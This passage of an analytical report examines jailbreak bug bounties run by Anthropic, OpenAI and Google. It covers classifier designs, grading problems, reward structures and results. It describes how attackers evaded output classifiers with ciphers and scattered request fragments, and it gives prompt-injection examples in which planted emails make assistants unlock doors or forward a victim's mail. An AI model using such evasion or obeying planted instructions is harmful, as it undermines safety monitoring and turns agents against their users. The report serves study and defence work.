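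Anthropic did not respond to this criticism when it published its results, but it may have applied the rule less strictly than it was written. It listed ciphers that got around the output classifier among the most successful strategies. It also said that some answers the grader had refused to judge would have passed after extra steps to undo their disguise, which suggests that the grader was already decoding some answers. If Anthropic translated coded answers before grading them, as it had in the 2024 bounty, the rule had little effect on participants. If it enforced the rule strictly, some people with usable answers would have failed, and the demo would have made the classifiers look stronger than they were.

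### The grader

Anthropic acknowledged that its grader made mistakes. The grader refused to grade about 1% of all submissions and 10% of those for question 4. Claude's safety training probably caused these refusals, because Anthropic found that a helpful-only model would have passed some of the answers Claude refused to grade. Such answers made up about 1% of the refusals on question 4, or roughly one in every thousand submissions for that question. Rerunning the grader would have changed the result for 0.26% of all submissions.

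Most of the people affected resubmitted. Six participants had passed question 7, and Anthropic regraded the submissions of the two who then failed question 8. The number of full passes stayed at four.

Pliny was much more critical of the grader, telling Latent Space that it was very buggy and made many errors, passing bad answers and failing good ones. He and Anthropic could both be right, because running a grader twice shows only whether it is consistent, and a grader can consistently give credit for the wrong details. To settle the matter, Anthropic would have needed chemists to mark a sample of answers by hand, and it reported no such check.

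On launch day, VentureBeat described the requirement for one jailbreak across all eight levels, which is evidence against the podcast hosts' suggestion that Anthropic had changed the rules partway through. But it was unclear what counted as one jailbreak. Pliny pointed out that the question changes at every level and that a conversation can run over several turns, so no two attempts are identical. The organizers' definitions also differed. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* defines a universal jailbreak as a single input that works consistently, while Anthropic described it as a prompting strategy that works on all eight questions. Under the looser definition, someone has to decide how much a strategy can change between questions before it counts as a different one. Anthropic's decision on this meant Senft-Grupp could not claim a universal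 jailbreak.

### Prizes and data

The first complaints about pay came before Anthropic announced prizes on 5 February. TechRadar's *Anthropic has a new security system* quotes a Twitter user who accused Anthropic of "having the community do your work for you with no reward". TestingCatalog's *Claude AI's new safeguard* (2025) shows that Pliny posted a public notice about the challenge on 4 February. On the podcast, he recalled asking what he would gain by starting again after the bug.

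The prizes addressed only part of the complaint. Anthropic paid $55,000, or about $15 for each hour the 339 participants worked, compared with about $20 an hour in the 2024 bounty, and 335 of them received nothing. Many may have taken part for fun or for the reputation. Asanova, one of the winners, praised the challenge in HackerOne's account of it, though HackerOne had helped run it.

Pliny said he had expected Anthropic to respond with a bounty, but he wanted the data more than the money and refused to take part unless the company published what participants had typed. He argued that no company has enough researchers to find every weakness in its models, so the people who help should at least be able to learn from the results. He was willing to accept a delay before publication. Anthropic did not publish the data, and he did not take part.

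Anthropic had said from the start that it would use the data to strengthen its classifiers, so participants knew their attempts had value to the company. When it published the results, it did not explain why it was keeping the conversations private. The successful ones contained working jailbreaks and detailed answers about chemical weapons, which is reason enough to withhold them. Most of the 800,000 chats were failed attempts, which would have carried less risk if published, though a prompt that failed against Claude's classifiers might still work on a model without any.

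## Anthropic's standing bounty since May 2025

In May 2025, three months after the public demo closed, Anthropic ran another short bounty on unreleased classifiers. Four days after it ended, the company replaced it with a permanent program on its deployed models. Participants found universal jailbreaks in two versions of the classifiers, but none in the version Anthropic described in January 2026. Anthropic has published much more about the program's rules than about what participants found.

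### The May 2025 round

Anthropic (2025) invited researchers from the 2024 bounty to attack an updated version of its classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and also took applications from new researchers. It offered up to $25,000 for a verified universal jailbreak that could help with CBRN weapons, $10,000 more than the 2024 maximum. The round closed on 18 May. On 22 May, Anthropic moved the participants to a continuing program on its new model, Claude Opus 4. It also began accepting reports of universal jailbreaks that people had found on social media and forums, if the jailbreaks unlocked help with biological threats.

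In the safeguards report it published that month, Anthropic wrote that the bounty and other red teaming had found several methods of extracting dangerous information. Most of them produced answers much worse than an unguarded model's, and Anthropic said it had effective fixes for all of them. It did not say how many were universal or which came from the bounty.

It also replayed successful attacks from the 2024 bounty. The classifiers it was about to release blocked 98.3% of them, compared with 93.1% for the 2024 prototype. However, those attacks weren't designed to beat the newer classifiers.

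*Constitutional Classifiers++*, published eight months later, compares four versions of Anthropic's classifiers. The oldest version used separate input and output classifiers to protect Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In 695,000 queries, bounty participants found 13 attacks on it that Anthropic called high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning that they got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. Four of the 13 worked on all eight questions, and the people who found them reported spending 27 hours on average. Anthropic does not say which bounty this was, but the model matches the May 2025 round, so the figures probably come at least partly from it. If so, skilled people could break safeguards closely related to those on Claude Opus 4 in less than a normal working week.

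### What the standing program is for

Anthropic lists four aims on the program's rules page, including finding universal jailbreaks in deployed models that have ASL-3 protections and continuously checking how well those protections work. A one-week contest cannot provide a continuous check, because Anthropic keeps changing its classifiers and attackers keep learning.

The bounty also aims to test whether Anthropic's monitoring detects attacks. The classifiers that block replies have to be fast and cheap to run because a user is waiting. Anthropic has also run slower, more powerful classifiers over conversations afterwards, which it calls offline monitoring. It normally cannot know how many successful attacks this monitoring misses, but the bounty provides a set of attacks known to have succeeded, so Anthropic can count how many the monitoring flags. Anthropic announced this test in its 2025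 safeguards report but gave no results. In a February 2026 Risk Report, it listed "de-emphasizing offline monitoring" among its changes since the 2025 report. The bounty's rules page still included the aim in March.

The last aim is to give people one legitimate channel for reporting jailbreaks that are already public. The person who first spots one on a forum may not have invented it. However, Anthropic offers its top reward for "novel" jailbreaks and does not explain in its rules whether one copied from a forum can qualify.

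The May 2025 round covered all CBRN weapons, but the standing program pays only for answers to a set of biological questions, which Anthropic shares with accepted participants. Ordinary software flaws go to a separate program, which Anthropic moved to a new HackerOne page in May 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Jailbreaks that unlock hacking help have their own bounty, which Anthropic opened when it brought back Claude Fable 5 after a government ban, according to El lado del mal.

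Anthropic still chooses who takes part. It told researchers in 2024 that it planned to expand the bounty after an invitation-only start, in a message published in HackerOne's *Anthropic Expands Their Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*. In 2026, people still had to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement, although Anthropic reviewed applications continuously. Anthropic says the program has averaged more than 100 active participants a month since May 2025. Few of its competitors offered anything similar in mid-2025. Future of Life Institute's *Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (July 2025) lists no bounty at DeepSeek, a program at Google that excluded jailbreaks, and programs at Meta restricted to privacy and security flaws.

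### The rule changes

Anthropic changed how participants access its models before testing the third of the four systems in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Until then, it had given them credits for its ordinary programming interface, which they could use up in the middle of an attack or spend on things other than red teaming. Anthropic replaced the credits with a model alias, a special model name that participants can query for free. The alias leads to Anthropic's most advanced model with its current live classifiers, so participants attack the system that customers use.

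Free access can still attract people who just want to use Claude. Anthropic counts red-teaming queries only from users whose requests the classifiers refuse more than 5% of the time. This filter is sensible, but it would also exclude a very skilled attacker who rarely triggered the classifiers.

Participants also had trouble knowing what the grader wanted, which had frustrated people in both earlier contests. Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants the old ones to practice on, along with their grading rubrics. It found that this improved the quality of submissions. The practice questions probably also make the test harder for the classifiers, because a participant who has seen several rubrics can guess what kind of detail the next one will contain. They also give participants more help than a real attacker would have.

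Some participants had been submitting vague answers or attacks that worked on only a few questions. Anthropic therefore rewrote its definition of a universal jailbreak to emphasize detailed, actionable answers to multiple questions. It raised the maximum reward to $35,000 and paid more for universal jailbreaks and less for attacks that answered fewer questions. It kept some payment for partial success because, according to its Risk Report, this helps with participation.

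The new rules also required participants to record how they developed an attack and how long it took. This gives Anthropic better data on how much effort an attack needs, though participants still estimate the hours themselves.

### What a jailbreak pays

In 2025 the program paid between $1,500 and $26,000. Anthropic estimated that a skilled person who found a high-quality universal jailbreak in about 50 hours would earn $520 an hour, a figure that applies only to people who succeed. It also estimated that the four people who passed every level of the February 2025 demo needed about 50 hours on average. The fastest took at least 33 hours.

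Under the 2024 rules, a participant who had reached half the detail of an answer given without safeguards had no reason to seek more. Anthropic later added a bonus for more detailed answers. An answer with at least 75% of the detail counts as a "strong pass", and each additional strong pass multiplies the reward by 1.05.

Anthropic has not published the payment for each number of questions or explained exactly how the multipliers combine, so a worked example needs some assumptions. Suppose that a jailbreak answering all eight questions earns a base payment of $25,000, that every strong pass counts, that the multipliers compound, and that the $35,000 maximum applies to the final total. A participant with three strong passes would then receive

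$$\$25{,}000 \times 1.05^3 \approx \$28{,}941.$$

With seven strong passes the formula gives about $35,178, which the cap would cut to $35,000. An eighth would add nothing.

On these assumptions, each strong pass is worth roughly $1,250 to $1,600, or about three hours' work at Anthropic's estimated rate. That is a modest reward for turning a barely adequate answer into a good one, but it gives participants some reason to try. It also gives Anthropic better evidence of how much a jailbreak can extract.

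The maximum is uncertain too. The January 2026 paper and the March rules page both give $35,000, but Anthropic gives $45,000 in the Risk Report it published between them. If the cap applied only to the base payment, a participant with a $35,000 base and three strong passes would receive about $40,517 with bonuses, and totals above $45,000 would be possible. Alternatively, one of the documents may have been out of date.

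### Results for four versions of the classifiers

The older design still had the weakness exposed by the February 2025 demo. Its output classifier checked replies without the requests that explained disguised ones. Attackers could also split a forbidden request into pieces and scatter them through harmless text. Anthropic first replaced the input classifier with an exchange classifier, which checks the reply in the context of the request, and tested it without the output classifier. The exchange classifier caught more attacks but cost 50% more to run.

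To reduce computation, Anthropic first screened exchanges with a smaller classifier, which passed only the suspicious ones, about 10% of traffic, to a stronger classifier. In the final version, the activation probe described earlier replaced the smaller classifier.

| System | Model protected | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Answered all eight questions | Compute, relative to the old pair | Traffic refused |
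|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage classifiers | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | None at near-full detail | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system. On that estimate, they averaged nearly two queries a minute, which suggests that some used scripts. The single high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find.

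The clearest result is that the final system needs about an eighth of the computing power of the two-stage version. Anthropic estimates that it would add about 1% to the computing power needed to run Claude Opus 4. Its refusal rate is also very low, at 0.050% of real traffic in a month-long trial in December 2025. Anthropic reports this as an 87% drop from the 0.38% in its original paper. That comparison is generous, because the old pair of classifiers in the table refused 0.073% of traffic, and the two-stage version refused less than the final one.

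The evidence that the final system is harder to break is weaker. Participants found 0.005 high-risk vulnerabilities per thousand queries, the lowest rate of the four, but this rests on one discovery. If the final system were exactly as easy to break as the two-stage version, 198,000 queries would turn up about 1.74 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, and the chance of finding one or none would be

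$$e^{-1.74}(1 + 1.74) \approx 0.48.$$

One discovery is therefore about what one would expect if nothing had improved. The same calculation for the old pair gives a chance of about 12%, which is better evidence of progress since early 2025 but still not statistically significant by the usual standard. The calculation treats every query as equally likely to succeed, which is unrealistic when one participant may send thousands of variations on the same idea. The rules, the questions and the protected model also changed between tests, so some of the difference may not be due to the classifiers.

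The claim that nobody found a universal jailbreak in the final system depends on the definition of the term. In this paper Anthropic restates its definition as a strategy that works on "a majority" of the questions in a subject. The one high-risk vulnerability produced answers to at least six of the eight questions with half the detail or more, which seems to meet that definition. Anthropic's headline result uses a stricter test that requires answers to all eight. This is defensible, since participants were working toward the program's rules, but someone planning an attack might be satisfied with six.

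According to a footnote about the two-stage system, bounty participants did not get answers to all eight questions at a level of detail similar to an unguarded model's. More worryingly, expert red teamers working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks, although this took substantial effort and automated tools. Anthropic does not identify the red teamers, but it thanks the UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart CAISI, and the research organization FAR.AI for testing various versions of the system.

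Government testers have also had advantages that may help explain such a gap. Anthropic says in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* that it gave them direct access to classifier scores, so they could see how close an attempt came to getting through and adjust it. An attacker who sees only whether a reply was blocked gets much less information. The bounty may therefore be a better guide to the abilities of skilled outsiders than to those of a well-resourced team.

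### How a finding changes the defense

A participant who thinks a jailbreak works submits it through HackerOne, and an automated grader checks how informative the resulting answers are. Anthropic says it then decides how urgently to respond by considering whether the jailbreak is widely known, how universal it is, how good its answers are, how much a fix would cost, and how a fix would affect legitimate users.

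Anthropic first responds to most attacks by adjusting the classifiers, which it said in 2025 it could often do in one to ten days. It retrains them on machine-written variations of the reported jailbreak, as in the test described earlier. If the attack exploits a weakness in the design, Anthropic expects the fix to take weeks or months. The move to exchange classifiers was one such fix.

Because participants use the free alias, Anthropic can watch their attempts and train on them, including the ones that fail, without waiting for someone to submit a report. This is a significant benefit of a standing program over a contest. A contest produces a large set of attacks on one version of the system, and the set goes out of date as the system changes.

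During development and red teaming, Anthropic found that bugs in the surrounding software can work as jailbreaks even when the classifiers' judgment is not at fault, and it concluded that reliable infrastructure is a security requirement. In the 2024 bounty, it had excluded one such bug when judging whether anyone had beaten the classifiers. Anthropic wrote in its 2025 safeguards report that it would treat public jailbreaks caused by infrastructure failures as legitimate vulnerabilities, which is the better policy for a deployed product.

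When Anthropic plans a significant change to its classifiers, it usually runs a dedicated bounty on the new version first, as it did before launching Claude Fable 5. Participants in the standing program may therefore switch between attacking the live system and its planned replacement.

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said it had fixed all but the most recent of the jailbreaks it had learned of through the bounty and other outside testing, but that the fixes had taken longer than expected. It said it knew of no publicly available universal jailbreak since May 2025. Its contractors had not found any in the private forums and markets they monitor either, though Anthropic acknowledged that they might not have gained access to the right ones.

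The slow repairs matter for Anthropic's prediction that a highly effective public jailbreak would be available on no more than about one day in every five to ten. A public jailbreak that took ten days to fix would use up that allowance for 50 to 100 days. Anthropic might fix a public jailbreak faster than a private one, since its response depends partly on whether a jailbreak is public. This was untested as of February 2026 because, by Anthropic's account, none had become public.

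### How useful the jailbroken answers are

Anthropic often says that a successful jailbreak makes Claude less capable, because the model has to work through a disguise or a complicated set of instructions. It tested this by giving Claude Opus 4 a hard set of graduate-level science questions with and without two attacks. The model answered 74.2% correctly without them, 49% with one attack, and 32.3% with the other. The difference between the two attacks suggests that a better one could reduce accuracy less, as Anthropic points out.

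Anthropic also ran a small trial in which it asked 24 participants with a science or technical background but no experience in biology to write a plan for acquiring an infectious virus. One group of eight had only internet search, a second also had a model without safeguards, and the third had a guarded model plus a tool that applied a jailbreak developed by an expert red teamer. Biosecurity specialists graded the plans.

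The group with the unguarded model did significantly better than the other two. The group with the jailbreak did about as well as the group with only internet search, even though Anthropic had given it an extra day because of technical problems. This is good evidence that people using this jailbreak lost most of the model's help. But with eight people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a smaller benefit. It also tested only one jailbreak, on beginners, and Anthropic warns that the result may not apply to others. Someone with a biology degree might have gotten more from the same degraded answers.

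### What remains private

Little is public about what the standing program has found. In its February 2026 discussion of the jailbreaks it had learned of, Anthropic does not say how many there were or how many days each took to fix. It has also removed some details about the program and the jailbreaks for public safety reasons. Anthropic has good reason to withhold the methods and the questions, but the number of universal jailbreaks found each quarter and the typical time to fix them would be much less useful to an attacker. Outsiders could use those figures to check whether the system was improving.

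Two of the system cards that Anthropic publishes with new models have a section headed "live bug bounty." The heading can be misleading, because in both cards the section falls under prompt injection against AI agents and does not describe a test of the biological safeguards.

The bounty also could not have revealed the largest known gap in those safeguards, because participants attacked an alias that led to a model with its classifiers switched on. From May 2025 to April 2026, the biological classifiers did not run on any traffic through the platforms that Anthropic uses to collect human feedback on its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, an article on the company's August 2026 Risk Report. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges.

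## OpenAI's bounties for biological jailbreaks

OpenAI has disclosed even less about the results of its bounties than Anthropic has about its standing bounty. Since July 2025, OpenAI has run four rounds of bounties for biological jailbreaks and published rules for each, but it does not appear to have published any winners, payouts or report counts. Within a year, it changed the rules by halving the number of questions, doubling the top reward and dropping a prize for less elegant attacks.

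### The four rounds

OpenAI (2026) leaves jailbreaks to private campaigns. The first, announced in *Agent bio bug bounty* (OpenAI, 2025), covered ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse websites and carry out tasks. The second covered GPT-5. The third covered GPT-5.5, but only in Codex Desktop, the desktop app for OpenAI's coding agent. In July 2026, OpenAI turned the third campaign into a continuing program, starting with GPT-5.6.

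| | ChatGPT agent | GPT-5 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 onward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | ChatGPT agent | Not specified | Codex Desktop only | Not specified |
| Questions | 10, biology and chemistry | 10, biology and chemistry | 5, biology | Biology; number not published |
| Reward for one prompt that answers everything | $25,000, first winner only | $25,000, first winner only | $25,000, first winner only; $50,000 from 9 July | $50,000 |
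| Reward for several prompts that together answer everything | $10,000, first team only | $10,000, first team only | None listed | None listed |
| Partial wins | At OpenAI's discretion | At OpenAI's discretion | At OpenAI's discretion | At OpenAI's discretion |
| Applications | 17 to 29 July 2025 | 25 August to 15 September 2025 | 23 April to 22 June 2026 | Rolling, from 9 July 2026 |
| Testing | From 29 July 2025 | From 16 September 2025 | Until 27 July 2026 | Ongoing |
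| Entry | Invitation or application; non-disclosure agreement | Same | Same | Application; non-disclosure agreement |

In the first two rounds, applicants had to send a short account of their track record and a 150-word plan. For the continuing program, OpenAI asks only for applicants' name, affiliation and experience, and it did not require people who had applied to the GPT-5.5 round to reapply. Newcomers had little time to apply to the GPT-5 round, since OpenAI's *GPT-5 bio bug bounty* (2025) is dated 5 September, eleven days after applications opened and ten days before they closed.

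OpenAI has been inconsistent about whether it calls these programs public. In *GPT 5.5*, the blogger thezvi quotes the company's system card for that model (the safety report that accompanies a release) as announcing a "public bug bounty program" for "selected" researchers. In July, OpenAI called the successor program private, although anyone could apply and OpenAI chose among the applicants, much as before.

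### The winning test

In the GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 rounds, a tester had to find one prompt that got the model to answer every question "from a clean chat without prompting moderation." A clean chat is a new conversation, so the tester could not use earlier messages to coax the model into cooperating. One prompt presumably means a fixed text into which the tester inserts each question. OpenAI's public terms don't specify how much of that text may change between questions, an ambiguity that also caused problems in Anthropic's 2025 demo.

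Moderation is the least clear of the conditions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the company's newest flagship model, describes the company's monitoring. A fast classifier first decides whether a conversation concerns biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a second model, trained to reason about safety policy, checks the reply against a list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. Since GPT-5.6, OpenAI has added another classifier for some higher-risk uses. It reads the model's activations and pauses the reply while a separate check decides whether to block it.

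The first of these stages would flag almost any answer to a biology question, so a tester who had to avoid it could never win. In the bounty, "moderation" must therefore refer to a later step, most likely a blocked reply. The ChatGPT agent terms did not include the moderation condition. OpenAI may have thought it obvious, since a blocked reply contains no answer. The condition matters only if moderation can react to an answer without blocking it, for instance by flagging the account afterwards.

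A method can be dangerous and still fail this test. Suppose the five questions were about the flour, yeast, kneading, rising and oven needed to bake bread. A tester finds that the model will fully explain flour, kneading and rising if she first chats with it about the history of milling. She gets an answer about yeast only after rewording her request and being blocked twice by the monitor. The oven question never works, so she looks up the temperature in a book. She can now bake a loaf, but she has failed every condition because she used a chat with earlier messages in it, needed more than one prompt, got only four of the five answers, and set off moderation. She could receive at most a discretionary award.

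OpenAI has a reasonable case for preferring jailbreaks that never set off moderation, since they give the company no warning. In the Astra card, it assumes, as Anthropic does, that someone building a biological weapon would need "repeated, tailored troubleshooting across multiple steps," and it relies on refusals, blocks and bans to make that difficult. A method that sets off moderation would leave a trail of blocked requests, and OpenAI says that repeated attempts to get actionable biological help can lead it to restrict or ban an account.

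Troubleshooting usually happens within a conversation, where someone whose experiment failed describes what went wrong and asks what to change. The bounty's fixed list of questions, asked in fresh chats, does not show whether a jailbreak keeps working through such follow-ups. OpenAI tested for this with Astra, using automated attackers that adjusted their approach over several turns. It counted the model as successful only if it gave no unsafe help in any of a set number of attempts. A user who got unsafe help once would defeat the model by that standard but could still fail to win the bounty.

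### Ten questions, then five

Halving the number of questions probably made the prize easier to win, but how much easier depends on a rule that OpenAI hasn't published, which is whether testers may try again when a question fails. Suppose a prompt gets a good answer to any given question four times out of five. If the tester has one attempt per question, the chance of clearing the whole list is

$$0.8^{10} \approx 0.11 \quad \text{for ten questions, and} \quad 0.8^{5} \approx 0.33 \quad \text{for five.}$$

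If an attacker has an 80% chance of success on each attempt and may try each question three times, she gets an answer to any given question with probability $1 - 0.2^3 = 0.992$. Her chance of clearing the list is then about 92% with ten questions and 96% with five, so cutting the list from ten to five would hardly matter. A real attacker can nearly always try again, so a bounty that allowed only one attempt would make the safeguards look stronger than they are.

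These figures treat all questions as equally hard, but difficulty varied in Anthropic's 2024 bounty and surely varies here. If OpenAI kept its five hardest questions, the new list could be almost as hard as the old one. OpenAI also stopped asking about chemistry, so no round since 2025 has tested the safeguards against chemical weapons, although the Astra card treats biological and chemical misuse as a single risk.

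OpenAI gave no reason in the April terms for restricting the bounty to Codex Desktop. One possible reason is that Codex is harder to protect, because an agent that reads files and runs commands gives an attacker more places to hide text than a chat window does. OpenAI may also have wanted everyone to attack the same product so that reports would be easier to reproduce. Either way, an unclaimed prize in this round would be weak evidence about the safeguards in ChatGPT or the API. OpenAI says in the Astra card that its enforcement thresholds and practices vary by product, so a method that failed in Codex might have worked elsewhere.

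### What the rewards encourage

As announced, OpenAI's first three rounds reserved the main prize for the first person to succeed, even if someone else later succeeded with an entirely different method. An ordinary bug bounty instead rewards the first report of each flaw. OpenAI's rule keeps the cost predictable and gives testers a reason to report quickly, but a tester who heard that someone else had won would have much less reason to continue. OpenAI would want to know about the second method too, since a fix for the first might not stop it.

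The rule also makes the prize worth less than it looks. Suppose twenty testers each have a one in ten chance of finding a universal jailbreak, independently of one another, and all work at the same speed. The chance that a particular tester finds one first is

$$\frac{1 - 0.9^{20}}{20} \approx 0.044.$$

A $25,000 prize is then worth about $1,100 on average to each tester, compared with $2,500 if OpenAI paid everyone who succeeded. A tester who expects to spend 100 hours on the task would average about $11 an hour. The number of testers and their chances are invented, and the estimate leaves out discretionary awards, but in general the prize is worth less to each person when the competition is more capable.

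In July 2026, OpenAI offered $50,000 for "a universal jailbreak" and no longer mentioned the first winner. It did not explicitly say that it had dropped the one-winner limit, but if it now pays everyone who succeeds, the same tester's average prize is $5,000, more than four times what it was in April. OpenAI also did not explain why it raised the reward. Competition for the same small pool of testers may have contributed, since Anthropic had already raised its own top reward. GPT-5.6 was also probably harder to jailbreak because an extra classifier reads its activations.

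OpenAI should arguably have kept the $10,000 prize for using several prompts. It rewarded something close to the baker's method, in which the attacker gets every answer but needs a different approach for some questions. In the first two rounds, a team that managed this knew what it would earn. Since April 2026, any payment has been at OpenAI's discretion, as with other partial wins.

OpenAI has published no scale for these partial awards. The application pages for GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 listed the value of the program as $0 to $25,000. A tester with four answers out of five therefore can't tell whether she has earned nothing or most of the prize, so she can't judge how much another week of work could add. Anthropic, by contrast, ties payment to the number of questions answered. Discretion lets OpenAI pay well for an attack that its rules did not anticipate. A published minimum for each question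 answered would preserve that flexibility and give people a reason to report incomplete attacks.

### Results

OpenAI has not announced results from any of the four rounds. Testing in the ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 rounds began in the summer and autumn of 2025. The GPT-5.5 round closed on 27 July 2026, and the continuing program has been running since that month. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) came out on 23 April, the day applications for the GPT-5.5 round opened, so it was too early to include any results from that round.

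The July announcement suggests that nobody had won the main GPT-5.5 prize by 9 July. OpenAI raised the reward for GPT-5.5 as well as GPT-5.6, with 18 days of GPT-5.5 testing left. Under the April terms, only the first winner would get the main prize, so doubling it after someone had won would have been pointless unless OpenAI was also changing that rule. This isn't strong evidence, because the new offer is loosely worded.

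The Astra card is the most recent document in which OpenAI might have reported bounty results, but its account of jailbreak testing includes none. That account covers automated attacks, an evaluation by the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and work by four private red-teaming companies. The companies found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which required an attack to unlock forbidden behavior while leaving the model able to do the task well. Unlike ordinary users, they could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked an attempt, so their failure is stronger evidence for the safeguards than a similar failure by bounty participants without that access would be. However, OpenAI describes the companies' method in detail only for cybersecurity.

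OpenAI also runs large automated searches for jailbreaks. In its system card for GPT-5.6, it reports using more than 700,000 A100-equivalent hours of computing to look for universal jailbreaks, which would take a single Nvidia A100 chip about 80 years. For Astra, it gives a partial figure of 200,000 hours, which counts only the computing used by the model under attack. With searches on this scale, the bounty is probably most useful for attracting people who think of attacks the automated systems miss.

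The Astra card also contains the best public evidence of how well the models in the bounty could resist jailbreaks on their own. OpenAI had AI attackers write a fixed set of jailbreak prompts, then measured how often each model refused them with the production safeguards switched off.

| Share of attacks refused | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 11.5% | 5.8% | 97.3% |
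| Biology, severe | 12.1% | 10.3% | 98.2% |

The figures for the older models are low partly because the attackers had written the prompts to beat earlier models. On a separate set of severe biology prompts, which OpenAI drew from synthetic data, red teaming and real use, GPT-5.6 Sol gave a safe response 94.3% of the time. Its refusal training therefore worked in most cases but failed against determined automated attacks. Testers in the GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 rounds probably found the monitors much harder to get past than the model itself. If so, most of the difficulty came from the requirement not to set off moderation.

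The monitors also miss some requests. With safeguards in place, SecureBio tested both models on requests that it thought a model should refuse. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66.2% of them and Astra 82.9%, even counting replies that avoided the substance of the question as refusals. SecureBio noted that the answers GPT-5.6 Sol gave varied considerably in risk, so its refusal rate doesn't mean that a third of dangerous requests succeeded. The bounty's difficulty therefore depends heavily on which questions OpenAI chose, and those are secret.

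Astra is much more resistant on these measures, though somewhat more cautious with harmless questions. It allowed 95.3% of SecureBio's benign requests, compared with 99% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It is unclear whether the bounty program covers Astra. OpenAI designed the continuing program to cover its frontier models "starting with GPT-5.6 and going forward," but said it would tell its researchers about changes in scope. In October 2026, a month after Astra's release, OpenAI still listed only GPT-5.6 on the program's public page.

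## Google and OpenAI programs that pay for hijacked agents but not for jailbreaks

OpenAI pays for biological jailbreaks only through its private campaigns, and it excludes jailbreaks from the safety bounty it opened to the public in March 2026. Google has excluded jailbreaks from its public rewards since 2023. Both companies do pay for attacks that turn an AI product against the person using it. Google's stated reasons for excluding jailbreaks are strong objections to an open program that would pay for any jailbreak, but weaker objections to a small program that pays mainly for universal ones.

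### Attacks on the user

A jailbreak is an attack by the user, who gets a model to give her an answer that its developer has forbidden, in her own conversation. In a hijacking, the victim is the user of an AI agent, a model that can act through tools such as email or a web browser. She asks the agent to do an ordinary task, and it reads text that an attacker has planted. If the agent treats that text as an instruction, it acts for the attacker with her permissions. This kind of attack is called prompt injection.

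Google says it would pay for a flaw that lets a planted prompt make Google Home, its system for controlling household devices, unlock a door, according to Briefly's *Google's AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K*. For instance, a burglar could hide the instruction in an email, and the assistant could obey it when the homeowner asks for a summary of her inbox. Google's other example is a planted prompt that makes the assistant summarize all of the victim's email and send the summary to the attacker.

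Flaws like these fit an ordinary bug bounty fairly well because they involve an identifiable victim and a specific harm, and the company can often fix them outside the model. For instance, Google could require a PIN before any door unlocks, so the burglar's email would fail however he worded it.

### Google's rules from 2023 to 2026

Under its October 2023 rules, Google would pay for planted prompts that victims could not see and that changed their accounts or property. It would also pay for extracting private information from training data, for stealing the exact design or weights of a confidential model, and for inputs that reliably fooled a security control. It would not pay for forbidden or false content that people produced in their own sessions, or for harm that was already possible with other tools, such as giving a dangerous answer that anyone could find online.

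These two exclusions apply for different reasons. A jailbreak that only repeats what is online gives an attacker no capability gain, so there is little reason to pay for it. Google would still have excluded a jailbreak that gave a large capability gain, such as weapons instructions available nowhere else, because the attacker obtained them in his own session.

Google initially handled AI reports through a program that rewarded reports of abuse of its products, based on impact and probability. Under Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, impact depended on the privacy violations, financial loss or other harm an attack could cause and on how many users were at risk. Probability depended on what the attacker needed beforehand and how likely the victim was to notice. Google paid up to $13,337 for an attack that scored high on both and $1,337 for one that scored medium on both. If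 both were low, the finder received public credit but no money.

In October 2025, Google moved AI reports into a separate AI Vulnerability Reward Program. Two of its security managers said the scope of AI rewards "wasn't always clear" before then, according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*. The new program covers flaws where interacting with a generative AI system is an essential part of the attack, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. Google also combined its reward tables for abuse and security flaws, and a single panel now awards whichever amount is higher.

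Google's top category, rogue actions, covers attacks that change a victim's account or data with a clear effect on security. These attacks earn up to $20,000 in flagship products, which include Search, the Gemini apps and core Workspace applications such as Gmail. Bonuses for novelty and report quality can raise the reward to $30,000. In products Google ranks as standard, such as its coding agent Jules, the same attacks earn up to $15,000. Google pays up to $15,000 for attacks that steal sensitive data in flagship and standard products and up to $10,000 elsewhere, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*.

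The remaining categories include stealing a model's parameters, persistently manipulating a victim's AI environment, using features without authorization, causing lasting denial of service, and planting convincing phishing pages on Google's own sites.

When the program launched, SecurityWeek reported that prompt injections were out of scope, along with jailbreaks and alignment issues, while TechRadar listed them among the things Google would pay for. Google's examples suggest that it pays for a prompt injection when the planted text makes Gemini forward someone's email, which is theft, but not when it makes Gemini write something offensive, which is a content problem.

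Google announced several changes to its other programs in 2026, but none of them brought jailbreaks into the AI program. It revised its rewards for Android and Chrome flaws, stopped accepting some reports about its open-source software, and said it would start publishing its larger rewarded reports, beginning with those submitted in December.

### What Google has paid

By late 2024, a year after it published the first rules, Google had received more than 140 reports about its generative AI products and paid over $50,000. About one report in six led to a product fix, according to Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*. That is close to the rate across all of Google's reward programs, though the AI rules excluded the jailbreaks that many researchers wanted to send.

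Google has also invited selected researchers to attack its products together at live events, which have paid far more per report. The averages below are calculated from the published totals.

| Source of reports | Reports | Paid | Average per report |
|---|---|---|---|
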